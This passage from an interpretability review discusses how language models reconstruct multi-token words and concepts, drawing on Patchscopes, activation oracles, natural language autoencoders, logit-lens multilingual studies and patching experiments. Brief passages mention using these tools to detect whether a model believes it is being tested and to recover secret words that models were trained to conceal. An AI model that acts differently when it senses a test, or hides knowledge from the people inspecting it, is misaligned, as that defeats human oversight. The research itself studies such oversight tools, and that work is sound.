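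| Text | Tokens scored | Original model | Average of pieces | Decoded states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | new words | 32.2% | 17.8% | 28.4% |
| | all | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | new words | 28.0% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| | all | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | new words | 41.3% | 11.9% | 41.4% |
| | all | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

This is stronger evidence than a readout because the text doesn't prompt the model to repeat or explain the new token. The model has to treat the token as a word and predict what follows, so bad input rows would lower accuracy on all tokens. The averages did lower it, but the decoded states reduced it by less than one point. The state at the last piece, once rotated and adjusted, can therefore represent the whole word in a way that an average of its pieces can't.

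The adjustment leaves some room for doubt, because training could in principle have built the new rows almost from scratch. In Arabic, only about 700 words were added to the vocabulary, and each row has 4,096 entries. Unless the starting rows are linearly dependent, one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can map all 700 to any targets. The averages had the same training and still did badly, which counts against this possibility, but an average is a poor starting point because it ignores the order of the pieces. A fairer baseline would start from the state at the last piece one or two layers before Patchscopes could recover the word.

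The share of words that qualified also varied, from 73% in English Wikipedia to 58% in the biomedical abstracts and 16% in Arabic. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's inner lexicon lacks many Arabic words. Another possibility is that this model's tokenizer splits Arabic words into more pieces, which makes them harder to repeat without a mistake.

### Finishing a half-built word

Both tests pass the state through the whole network a second time. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that this second run can add information, so their method shows only what the model can decode from a state with further computation. For example, a state that represented only "Princess of Wales, late twentieth century" might be enough for the model to write "Diana". Similarly, a state that contained most of "northeastern" might lead the model to write the whole word, even though the first run had not finished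 building it at that layer.

Another of their experiments shows how much the second run can contribute. They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the state at the last token of a name, with target prompts such as "The largest city in x". When the question was who ran a company, the answer appeared in 48% of cases, compared with 5% for a trained linear probe. But the experiment included only facts that GPT-J could complete from ordinary text, so the state may have identified only the company, and the second run may have supplied the name of its chief executive. The scoring was also generous, because an answer counted if it appeared in the first 20 tokens for any choice of insertion layer.

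This makes it hard to use Patchscopes to find the layer at which a word forms. If Patchscopes recovers a word from layer 5, that layer holds enough information for the model to produce the word with further processing. When the state is inserted at the input, as in the repetition test, it goes through another 32 layers.

Inserting the hidden state at a higher layer reduces the extra processing, but the placeholder then passes through the lower layers as an ordinary "x", and later positions can attend to it there. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this is why their descriptions of names got closer to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly got worse.

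### When the output is wrong

A wrong answer may come from the prompt or from how the state was inserted. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) studied activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about hidden states. In their runs on Qwen3-8B, replacing the token embedding with the state worked much worse than adding the state after the second layer, though they did not test this formally. They note that the state after the first layer has a very small cosine similarity with the embedding, while later layers change its direction much less. A state from a later layer may therefore fit better after the early layers than at the input. Inserting the state more strongly also reduced invented details, raising the score for avoiding them from 79% to 85%.

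The same oracles tended to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On one task, their accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. Yet the gap between their scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracles had received the information even though their answers didn't show it. Llama-2-7b never repeated 22.6% of words, but some of these failures may have had similarly superficial causes, so this figure is at best an upper limit on the share of words the model doesn't form.

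Wrong answers can also be fluent and specific. One remedy is to ask several times and keep only answers that recur. Bauer and colleagues tried this on models that another team had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. A single answer from the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers and required at least 80% of them to agree, the oracle was right in 94.3% of the cases that met this threshold, but only 19.4% of cases did. Agreement filters out random guesses, but it wouldn't help if the oracle made the same plausible but wrong guess every time.

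### The reader's own knowledge

A more serious worry is that the model doing the writing (the reader) supplies the answer itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on facts such as a country's currency. It compared Patchscopes and a trained reader with a simple baseline that showed the model the original text and asked the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, Patchscopes answered 38% of the questions, the trained reader 64% and the baseline 64%. On Ministral-8B, the baseline did better than both.

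The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states at layer 15, which is called text inversion, and answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. This also scored about 64% on average, so a model reading the hidden states could do well by working out what the text said and answering from general knowledge.

Text inversion is an odd objection when studying word formation, because the word is part of the text and we want the reader to recover it. But as in the repetition test, the reader could recover the word from a record of its pieces alone.

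To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people and gave the reader hidden states from prompts containing their names. When the details fitted stereotypes about the names, the trained reader got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the details were made up too, both Patchscopes and the trained reader scored zero on every question, although the target model had learned the answers.

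They also reversed the experiment and taught the made-up details to the reader but not to the target. The reader's answers matched those details in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the question and the method. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could account for much of this. Still, the target had never encountered the details, so the matching answers must have come from the reader.

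### Replies from trained readers

The zeros may be partly due to the states not containing the facts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made their own version of the shuffled biographies. Their target models answered open questions about the invented people correctly more than 80% of the time, but did little better than chance when the same facts came as yes-or-no questions. Knowledge that depends this much on the form of the question may leave little trace in the state at a person's name.

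Karvonen and colleagues also trained their oracles on a wider range of tasks, including predicting the text before or after a state. On the biographies, the oracles for open models reached about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained reader, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. On models with a secret word, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The oracles had trained only on states from the original models, before anyone taught them the secrets, and the secret was never in the prompt. These successes are hard to explain unless the oracles got information from the states. But an oracle that is wrong four times out of five is unreliable on any one word, and Karvonen and colleagues note that theirs often guess when they have little information.

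Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, built a natural language autoencoder that describes a hidden state without being asked a question about it. One model describes the state in plain text, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The researchers argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer, because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" already suggests what to say. They concede that the describing model could still infer things the state doesn't contain.

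Accurate reconstruction is only weak evidence that a description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which one autoencoder began training with sensible descriptions and another with deliberately false ones. After training, the first explained 70% of the variance in the hidden states and the second 68%, but only 7.6% of the first one's claims about the text were plausible, and only 0.7% of the second one's.

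The false descriptions probably still allowed reconstruction because they usually quoted the final token correctly. An autoencoder whose training began with only the paragraph about that token explained 67% of the variance, so the token and its immediate context may be enough for most of the reconstruction. In one test, the text stopped partway through "exercise". The descriptions from both autoencoders correctly included the fragment "exer" and suggested "exercise" as the continuation, but most of the rest was wrong.

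*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related objection to Anthropic's evidence that its autoencoders can detect when a model believes it is being tested. The descriptions tended to mention testing less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, but the same pattern would appear if the state recorded only how artificial a prompt looked. Likewise, even if a description mentioned "unhappiness" whenever the word appeared, we wouldn't know whether the state held the whole word or its pieces.

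The best reply to the text-only baseline is in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Qwen3-8B was asked to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it did better when given descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states than when given the text. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. Qwen seems to have represented them internally without being able to report them when asked.

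The advantage may not extend to explaining behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether such tools help predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt, and none of the three improved on reading the transcript. When the edit did change the behavior, only 0.6% of the autoencoder's outputs contained an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the change.

The experiment with invented people suggests a cleaner test for words. A researcher could teach a model an invented word that its tokenizer splits into several pieces, then take the hidden state at the last piece and insert it into a copy of the model saved before that training. The copy could repeat the word just by identifying its pieces. If it could also explain what the word meant, that knowledge would have to come from the state.

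## From a decoded word to a concept

A model can output "unhappiness" just by repeating its pieces, so producing a word is weak evidence that the model represents its meaning. Translation is a better test because words in different languages, such as "flower" and the Chinese 花, can express the same concept but share no letters. If a hidden state decodes as "flower" while the model translates from French into Chinese, the model can't have copied that word from its input.

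### English in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found many such cases in Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One type of prompt listed four words with their Chinese translations, then gave a fifth word, such as "fleur", and stopped where its translation should begin. Other prompts asked the model to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. The researchers chose 139 single-token Chinese words whose English translations are also single tokens, so the logit lens gives a probability for each version directly.

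In translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The probability of the English word then rose sharply and declined, while that of the Chinese word grew slowly and jumped in the last five layers. The researchers avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final answer, which would hide this effect.

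The English-first pattern was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, and in Chinese the probabilities of the English and Chinese versions rose together. Tokenization may be part of the reason, since languages with more single-token words followed the pattern less closely. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones.

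The researchers also measured how much of a state the logit lens can read. Their measure, token energy, compares the state's alignment with the rows of U to the rows' alignment with one another:

energy² = average cos²(h, u) / average cos²(u, u′)

Here u and u′ are rows of U. In the 70-billion-parameter model, energy stayed near 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30% as Chinese words replaced English ones in the readout. So even when the lens assigned a high probability to "flower", most of the state lay in directions that hardly affected the readout. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model works with concepts rather than English words, though these are "concepts that are biased toward English".

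### Three explanations

These results fit at least three explanations. The model might translate its input into English, work with the English words and translate the answer back. It might represent a concept independently of any language, and the closest row of U is an English one because most of its training text was English. Or the readout might be biased toward English tokens whatever the state contains.

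The last two can work together. Suppose the concept adds 5 to the logits of both "flower" and 花, and an offset shared by all states adds another 2 to "flower". The concept raises both tokens equally, but the offset gives "flower" 88% of the probability between the two.

A preference for frequent tokens can't be the whole explanation, because it would produce "the" more often than "flower". In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) give further evidence of this. They had four models write sentences in several languages and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the logit-lens readouts. When the models wrote in Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. The Dutch results are harder to interpret, because words like "water" are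 spelled the same in English. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, very frequent English words like "the" and "and" seldom did.

Schut and colleagues favor the first explanation, or something close to it, in which models make key decisions in a space centered on English. To test this, they added vectors for topics such as animals to the hidden states while the model wrote in another language. Vectors built from English sentences worked best, better even than those built from sentences in the output language. If the representation were fully neutral, the language of the sentences should hardly matter. But the English vectors may have worked better only because these models represent topics more precisely in English.

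Another of their experiments supports a partly language-neutral representation. They blended the states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch. As they varied the proportions, the language of the answer shifted but accuracy changed little, so language and fact seem to be at least partly separable.

### The answer depends on the probe

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture model to the same hidden states. The mixture model fits a bell-shaped cloud to the states from each language and calculates which cloud a new state probably belongs to.

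On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the mixture model did. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, especially between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers. The tuned lens mostly favored the language of the task, but it may just have been predicting the model's output.

Bayazit and colleagues don't say which method is right, because they have no independent record of the model's internal language to check against. The methods may also be measuring different things. The clouds come from ordinary text in each language, so a state from a Turkish question could fall in the Turkish cloud because it keeps traces of Turkish spelling, even if its content is closest to an English row of U. A percentage of "English" therefore depends on both the state and the readout, and we can't tell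 from the logit lens alone which explanation is right.

### Moving a concept between languages

Activation patching tests what the model does with a state, not just how a researcher decodes it. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran Llama-2-7b on two prompts, one translating "book" from German into Italian and the other translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time. Counting layers from 0, the most likely output changed as follows:

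| Layer patched | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The output language therefore reaches the final position before the concept does. This is consistent with the model using one language-neutral concept of "book", but the model could also have a separate representation of "book" for each language and translate between them.

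To tell these apart, Dumas and colleagues took states from the last token of the word being translated, in prompts covering five input languages and five output languages, none of them English. They averaged the states and inserted the result at "lemon", starting at a chosen layer and continuing through all later ones. If each state is the sum of a concept and a language, the average keeps the concept:

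average of (z_book + z_language) = z_book + average of z_language

The model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability when the patch was averaged across languages than when it came from a single language pair. This suggests that the languages' representations of "book" are related, because averaging unrelated ones should have made the word harder to decode. Averaging over different prompts in one language pair gave no such gain. Five other models also did better with the average across languages.

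This is good evidence that the languages share a representation, but it doesn't rule out that the shared representation is English. If the model turned the German "Buch" and the Spanish "libro" into something like the English "book", the average would still work.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two possibilities. Using 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, they compared states averaged over dozens of non-English language pairs with states from a prompt that only copied English words. If the shared representation were English, the English states should work best whatever the output language. They worked best early in training when the output was English, but for Chinese and Russian output they did no better than the non-English averages, and sometimes worse.

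This is evidence against English being the shared representation in EuroLLM, though averaging many states may also have removed noise that remained in the English ones. The result may not apply to Llama-2, because English made up only a third to a half of EuroLLM's training text.

Körner and colleagues also found that a better translation after patching doesn't always mean a better concept. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Patching changed the model's translation from "avocado" to the expected "attorney", probably because other languages use different words for the two meanings and the average kept only the intended one. Some of the gain Dumas and colleagues found could have a similar cause.

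These experiments don't show when the concept forms. A patch that starts at layer 0 also replaces the state at every later layer, so it can succeed even if the concept appears only at layer 10. In Llama-2-7b, patches worked if they started by about layer 15, after which the final position had already received the relevant information from the word. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also reports that patching works only when it starts early. The cutoff is the latest layer at which a patch to the word's state can start and still have an effect, and the concept may have formed much earlier.

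### An English signal without content

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) separated the choice of English from the content of a text. They collected passages that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another, then copied the state at the end of the good prompt into the bad one. As a control, they copied a state from an unrelated passage, which could supply a language but not the right content.

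In Gemma-3-4B, when the good prompt asked for English, both kinds of state switched the output to English equally well at layer 16. Scores for overlap with the correct English translation rose from about 8 to 28.5 in both cases. The state from the matching passage pulled ahead only at layer 17. On multiple-choice questions, matching states raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while unrelated ones leveled off at 26%. (The matching state may have supplied only the letter of the right answer, which would count as content here but not as a concept.) The same order appeared in two other models:

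| Model | English | Content | Final target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, 34 layers | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 layers | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer call the first stage an English default. But the good prompts had asked for English, so the patch may have carried over that request. The better evidence for a default is that requests for most other languages took effect several layers later.

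A signal like this could help explain what Wendler and colleagues saw. If the model raises the scores of all English tokens and separately represents the concept of a flower, the logit lens will return "flower" even though the model never translated anything into English. This resembles the earlier example with an offset of 2, except that the model itself adds the offset.

### Latin letters that aren't English

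The logit lens can also return Latin letters that spell a word in another language. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-13B to rewrite the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. In the middle-to-upper layers, the lens returned "ka", "adu" and "va" before the corresponding Devanagari characters. These pieces spell the sound of the Malayalam word, "kaduva", so they are evidence about its pronunciation rather than its meaning.

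The researchers found romanized pieces in five models and with several target scripts. They counted a piece only if it ranked first with a probability above 10%, and they looked only at the last ten layers. They treated the result as "a decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence".

They tested the choice of script separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, they took the outputs of five attention heads from a Hindi prompt in Devanagari and inserted them while the model answered the same prompt in Latin letters. When they did this for every new token, all the answers switched to Devanagari. Doing the same with five random heads had no effect. Those five heads can control which script the model writes, but the result doesn't show that "ka" is a step toward the Devanagari character. A direct test would remove the direction for "ka" from the state and check whether the model still wrote the right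 character.

### The concept lens and the token lens

The state at "boat" has to hold both facts about boats and facts about the word's spelling, such as that it starts with "b" and looks like "coat". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that different attention heads copy these two kinds of information.

To find heads that carry whole words, the researchers gave models a random sequence followed by a multi-token word such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", and then began repeating the sequence. Just before the word was due to repeat, some heads raised the probability of its second token, "ax", which suggests that they carry the whole word. The researchers call these concept heads. Token heads, by contrast, raise the probability of whichever token comes next, even in a meaningless sequence.

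When the researchers disabled concept heads in Llama-2-7b, the model got worse at translation and synonyms but could still copy nonsense. Disabling token heads had the opposite effect. They then inserted the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model often translated the Spanish word into Chinese, so these heads seem to carry something that several languages share.

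Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, turned these heads into lenses. Each head reads a state through a matrix V and writes its result through a matrix O, so OVh is what the head would write if it attended only to h. The concept lens adds up these matrices for the 80 strongest concept heads:

L_concept = Σ OV, and the reading is L_concept h

The token lens does the same with the 80 strongest token heads. Neither lens needs training, and both return a vector rather than a word.

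The researchers tested the lenses on analogies. They took the states for four words, such as "Athens", "Greece", "China" and "Beijing", each after the same opening phrase, and applied a lens to each state. They then computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest word in that task was "Beijing". The concept lens reached 80% accuracy, compared with 47% for raw states. The token lens did best when the analogy changed a word's spelling, as in "code" to "coding".

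The test was easier than searching the whole vocabulary, and some wrong answers were words from the sum itself. Still, the raw states contained everything the lens received, so the improvement must come from giving less weight to irrelevant information. Keeping only the strongest 256 of the lens's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy.

### One cosine for two kinds of similarity

The results suggest that a single cosine over the whole state mixes meaning with spelling. Suppose each state is the sum of a meaning part and a spelling part at right angles, and the lengths of the parts are the same for every word. If meaning supplies a share w of the squared length, then

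cosine = w × (cosine of meanings) + (1 − w) × (cosine of spellings)

With invented values and w = 0.5, two very different pairs get the same score:

| Pair | Meaning | Spelling | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat, ship | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| boat, coat | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

Canonicity scores for split words have the same problem. In Llama-2-7b, the worst fifth of splits average 0.65. With w = 0.5, a split could reach that average with 1 for meaning and 0.3 for spelling, or with 0.3 for meaning and 1 for spelling. The model would have captured the word's meaning only in the first case.

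Computing the cosine after each lens would help tell these cases apart. The result would depend on what the 80 heads pick up, so a low score could also mean that other parts of the model read the meaning differently.

### What a claim about a concept requires

If the logit lens returns "flower", we know that one state in one prompt gives one English token a high score. To say that the model has the concept of a flower, we would also want to find a similar representation when the language, wording or context changes.

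The evidence for a shared representation is strongest across languages. There is also some evidence across contexts. When Dumas and colleagues inserted averaged states from translation prompts into a prompt that asked for a definition, the model wrote definitions about as good as those it wrote when given the word itself. Different wordings have had less attention. These patching experiments used single words, mostly simple nouns, so they don't show whether "dog" and "the animal that barks" lead to the same representation. Dumas and colleagues also left out concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

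The representation must also distinguish the concept from related ones. Körner and colleagues had native speakers label the model's mistakes, and many were near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt". Patched translations of rarer nouns were also wrong more often. A state that represented only "a piece of women's clothing" might still sometimes produce "skirt", and a researcher who counted only correct answers would credit it with the more specific concept.

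Testing only for similarity across languages makes this mistake more likely, because a vague representation can easily pass. If a model represented every flower only as "plant", its states for "rose" in French and Chinese would match very well, but so would its states for "rose" and "tulip". A better test would patch in "rose" and "tulip" from several languages and check that the model names the right flower each time and gives thorns only to the rose.

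## Testing whether the model uses the word it appears to hold

A lens or a probe can find a word in a hidden state even if no later layer uses it. To learn whether the model uses the word, a researcher has to change something inside the network, run the remaining layers and see whether the output changes.

Ablation removes part of the computation, such as a block's output or one direction of a state, but if the model then fails, the removal may only have damaged something else. Activation patching copies a vector from one run into another. If the model starts to treat the split word err + or like "poor" after receiving a vector from po + or, that vector carried something specific to "poor". A successful patch is therefore usually more informative than a drop in accuracy after ablation.

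### Removing the updates that decode to the word

The outputs of feed-forward blocks often match a split word a few layers before the hidden state does. To test whether the hidden state depends on these outputs, Kaplan and colleagues returned to words split before a suffix, such as connect + ion. For each word, they used the input-embedding lens to find the feed-forward blocks whose output at the suffix decoded to the whole word. They found such blocks in about 5% of layers, or one or two of the 32 in Llama-2-7b. When they set those blocks' outputs to zero, the retrieval rate fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen blocks had little effect.

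This experiment uses the same lens to choose the blocks and to score the result. A block qualifies because its output raises the lens's score for "connection", so removing that output directly lowers the score. The result is still informative, because later blocks could have restored the word and mostly didn't. But it doesn't show that the model relies on the blocks' output.

Kaplan and colleagues' test on capital cities avoids this problem because it scores the model's answer. They gave the model the prompt "The capital of [country] is", split single-token country names in two, and removed blocks in the same way.

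| Country name | Correct capital |
|---|---|
| Intact | 95% |
| Split | 88% |
| Split, random blocks zeroed | 74% |
| Split, blocks that decode to the country zeroed | 41% |

The blocks that decode to the country therefore matter much more than random ones. But zeroing a block removes everything it writes, and a block that writes "France" may also write facts about France that the model needs to predict "Paris". Repeating the test on intact country names would show how much of the loss comes from splitting.

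The random blocks also differ from the chosen ones in depth, since they can come from anywhere in the network. A closer control would zero the blocks chosen for a different country.

### How the last piece finds the others

To see when a word's last token draws on the earlier ones, Kaplan and colleagues measured how strongly the second token of 5,571 two-token words attended to the first. They compared this with how strongly single-token words attended to the token before them. The second tokens attended more strongly than the single-token words in layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0), and less strongly in layers 3 to 17. Their attention to the first token fell by up to 90% after the early layers.

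We would expect this pattern if the model gathered the pieces early and then made little use of them. However, an attention weight shows only how much a position contributes to the mixture, not what it contributes or whether later layers use it.

Kamoda and colleagues studied the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 from its weights alone, without running the model. GPT-2 starts with the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p. If we ignore normalization and biases, the attention score between a token i and an earlier token j is

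(e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j) = e_i W e_j + p_i W p_j + two mixed terms

The term e_i W e_j shows which tokens a head favors regardless of their positions. With "iens" as the current token, head 7 gave its two highest scores, out of 50,257, to "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". With "Jackson", it favored "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Head 7's scores separated common token pairs from others with an average AUROC of 0.88, while the lowest head's average was 0.29. The position terms favored nearby tokens, so the layer tends to attend to nearby tokens that often occur with the current one.

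Kamoda and colleagues say this explains only part of detokenization, because a single-token word also has neighbors but doesn't need to merge with them. They don't explain how the model turns the mechanism off in that case. In Llama-2-7b, the first layer doesn't seem to make the distinction, since single-token words attended slightly more to their neighbors there. The preference for pieces of the same word appears one layer later.

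### Removing words from single characters

Yang and colleagues tried to remove recovered words from the hidden states of questions fed in as single characters. At every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last, they took each of the tokenizer's usual tokens, such as "natural", and subtracted (h · w) w from every state h at that token's characters, where w is the token's row in U. This removes exactly the component along w only if w has length 1.

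Accuracy dropped substantially in all three models when the removal began in early layers, but the drop shrank quickly as the starting layer moved later. In Llama-3.2-3B, removal starting in the early layers did great harm even though only about a quarter of the tokens are recoverable there. Removal that began after the later rise in recovery did hardly any. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model needs the words recovered in early layers to understand the question and has little need for those recovered later.

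But runs that start earlier also remove the direction more times, since each run continues to the last layer. Removing the direction in only three layers at a time would separate the effect of depth from the effect of repetition. Yang and colleagues also report no comparison with random directions, so we don't know how much of the damage would come from any repeated edit of this size.

It is also unclear why Yang and colleagues found the words with E but removed them with U. The choice makes no difference in Gemma-2, where E and U are the same, but in Qwen2.5-7B the row for "natural" in U may point in a different direction from the row in E that revealed the word. The edit could then leave the recovered word mostly in place and remove something else, such as a tendency to output "natural" later. Yang and colleagues follow the logit lens in treating rows of U as directions for a token's identity.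 The Qwen result would be more convincing if removing the directions given by E had the same effect.

Blocking attention avoids the choice between E and U. Yang and colleagues gave a model "What is the capital of France?" split into single characters and stopped the letters of "France" from attending to one another. The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model's answers were still cities, mostly capitals, so the mask seems to have damaged one word and left the rest of the computation working, though this is only one prompt.

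### Pairs of words that share a piece

Busigin and Pinter designed their experiments to separate the effects of attention from those of the feed-forward blocks. They paired split words that share one piece, where the model rebuilds one word well and the other badly. They measured how well the model rebuilt a word by canonicity, the late-layer cosine similarity between the split word and the same word left intact.

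| Shared piece | Successful split | Failed split | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | 6,409 |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | 6,254 |

In the first row, both words end in "or", so the last position starts out identical in the two runs. Any later difference at that position must come from attention to "po" or "err". In the second row, attention can bring almost the same information from "fo" in both runs, so most of the difference must come from how the model processes "lder" or "od".

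They copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how similar the late state became to the intact successful word. In the first example, the patch should make err + or look like "poor". The result is a share of the original gap:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

When the words shared their last piece, patching the attention output of Layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits averaged 0.91, so this patch closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component. When the words shared their first piece, the same patch closed 1% of the gap, while patching the Layer 1 feed-forward output closed 53%.

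The attention outputs of the two runs were already nearly the same, with an average cosine of 0.95, so there was almost no difference to transfer. The 1% therefore doesn't mean that attention is unimportant in "folder".

The patches also changed what the model predicted next. This table shows how often its top next token matched the one after the intact successful word:

| Run | Shared last piece, attention patch | Shared first piece, feed-forward patch |
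|---|---|---|
| Failed split, unpatched | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Patched from an unrelated word | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Patched from the paired word | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Successful split | 60.4% | 64.0% |

The unrelated words rule out general disruption as the explanation. Busigin and Pinter also ran the attention patch on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the model has no pieces to combine. On a measure suited to both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary pairs and 50.8% for split words.

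They conclude that attention carries information from the first piece and the feed-forward block combines it with the last one. The evidence for the feed-forward claim is weaker. To turn fo + od into "folder", a patch has to supply information about "lder", and a feed-forward output could do that without having combined "lder" with "fo". Later layers could then combine the two, because "fo" is still available to them. A useful control would patch in the feed-forward output from another word that ends in "lder". If that worked equally well, it would suggest that the output carries information about "lder" rather than the whole word.

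### A signal that a lens would miss

Three attention heads in Layer 1 produce most of the effect. Patching head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7%, but patching all three closes 39%. The effect depends almost entirely on what the heads read from the first piece. Patching their attention patterns changes very little, presumably because the last piece attends to the first in both runs.

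The outputs of these heads point only slightly toward the whole word. Their average cosine with the word's embedding is 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.016, so 0.053 is clearly above chance as an average over thousands of words. But for any one word, if the embeddings of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary pointed in random directions, about 11 would have a higher cosine by chance. A researcher who decoded the heads' output with E would usually see unrelated tokens and might conclude that these heads have nothing to do with the word.

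Busigin and Pinter describe the output as a nudge toward the word's embedding, and the strength of the nudge has a rank correlation of 0.52 with successful reconstruction. However, the output's cosine with the embedding is 0.053, so the part along the embedding makes up only about 0.3% of the output's squared length. The feed-forward block may respond mainly to the other 99.7%. Patching each part separately would test this.

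### Lookup or composition

Kaplan and colleagues agree with Busigin and Pinter that attention gathers a word's pieces before feed-forward blocks produce the word, but they disagree about how the blocks do this. Kaplan and colleagues propose that the model retrieves the word from an inner lexicon stored in the blocks' weights. Busigin and Pinter argue that the Layer 1 block computes it through a continuous transformation.

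The same basic formula can describe both. In simplified form, a feed-forward block computes

output = Σ a(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Each unit i compares the input x with a vector kᵢ, and the function a turns the result into a weight for the output vector vᵢ. We would call this a lookup if one unit responded only to "poor" and wrote the vector for that word, and composition if thousands of units each responded a little and their outputs added up to that vector.

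To test for a discrete lookup, Busigin and Pinter multiplied the Layer 1 block's output by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, then declined. They say the lack of a step or threshold rules out discrete retrieval.

I don't think the smooth curve can do that, because a lookup would produce one too.

 Suppose a block retrieves a stored vector (0, 2), all or nothing, and adds it to the state (1, 0) to give the word's vector, (1, 2). Scaling the retrieved vector gives:

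| α | State | Cosine with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.95 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | 0.98 |

The curve is smooth and declines after α = 1, even though the block made a discrete selection. The scaling applies to the block's output, so it mostly tests how the rest of the network responds. A better test would change the block's input, for example by gradually blending the attention output for "err" into the one for "po". The block's output should then switch abruptly from one word to the other if the block performs a lookup, or pass through intermediate states if it composes the word.

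Kaplan and colleagues call the lexicon "soft" rather than a strict dictionary, because the model combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. Their typo results also support some form of stored knowledge. Busigin and Pinter's patches give better evidence about which components matter and how early.

The two studies also seem to disagree about depth. Busigin and Pinter found that zeroing any one feed-forward block after Layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. Kaplan and colleagues found that the blocks' outputs begin to match words only around layers 3 to 4, and that removing the matching blocks did great damage. But Kaplan and colleagues chose which blocks to remove separately for each word. If each word depends on one or two blocks at varying depths, zeroing the same block for every word would harm only a few words and barely change the average.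 The studies also measured different things. A state can stop matching a row of E in the middle layers and still resemble the intact word's state at Layer 30.

### Longer words and other models

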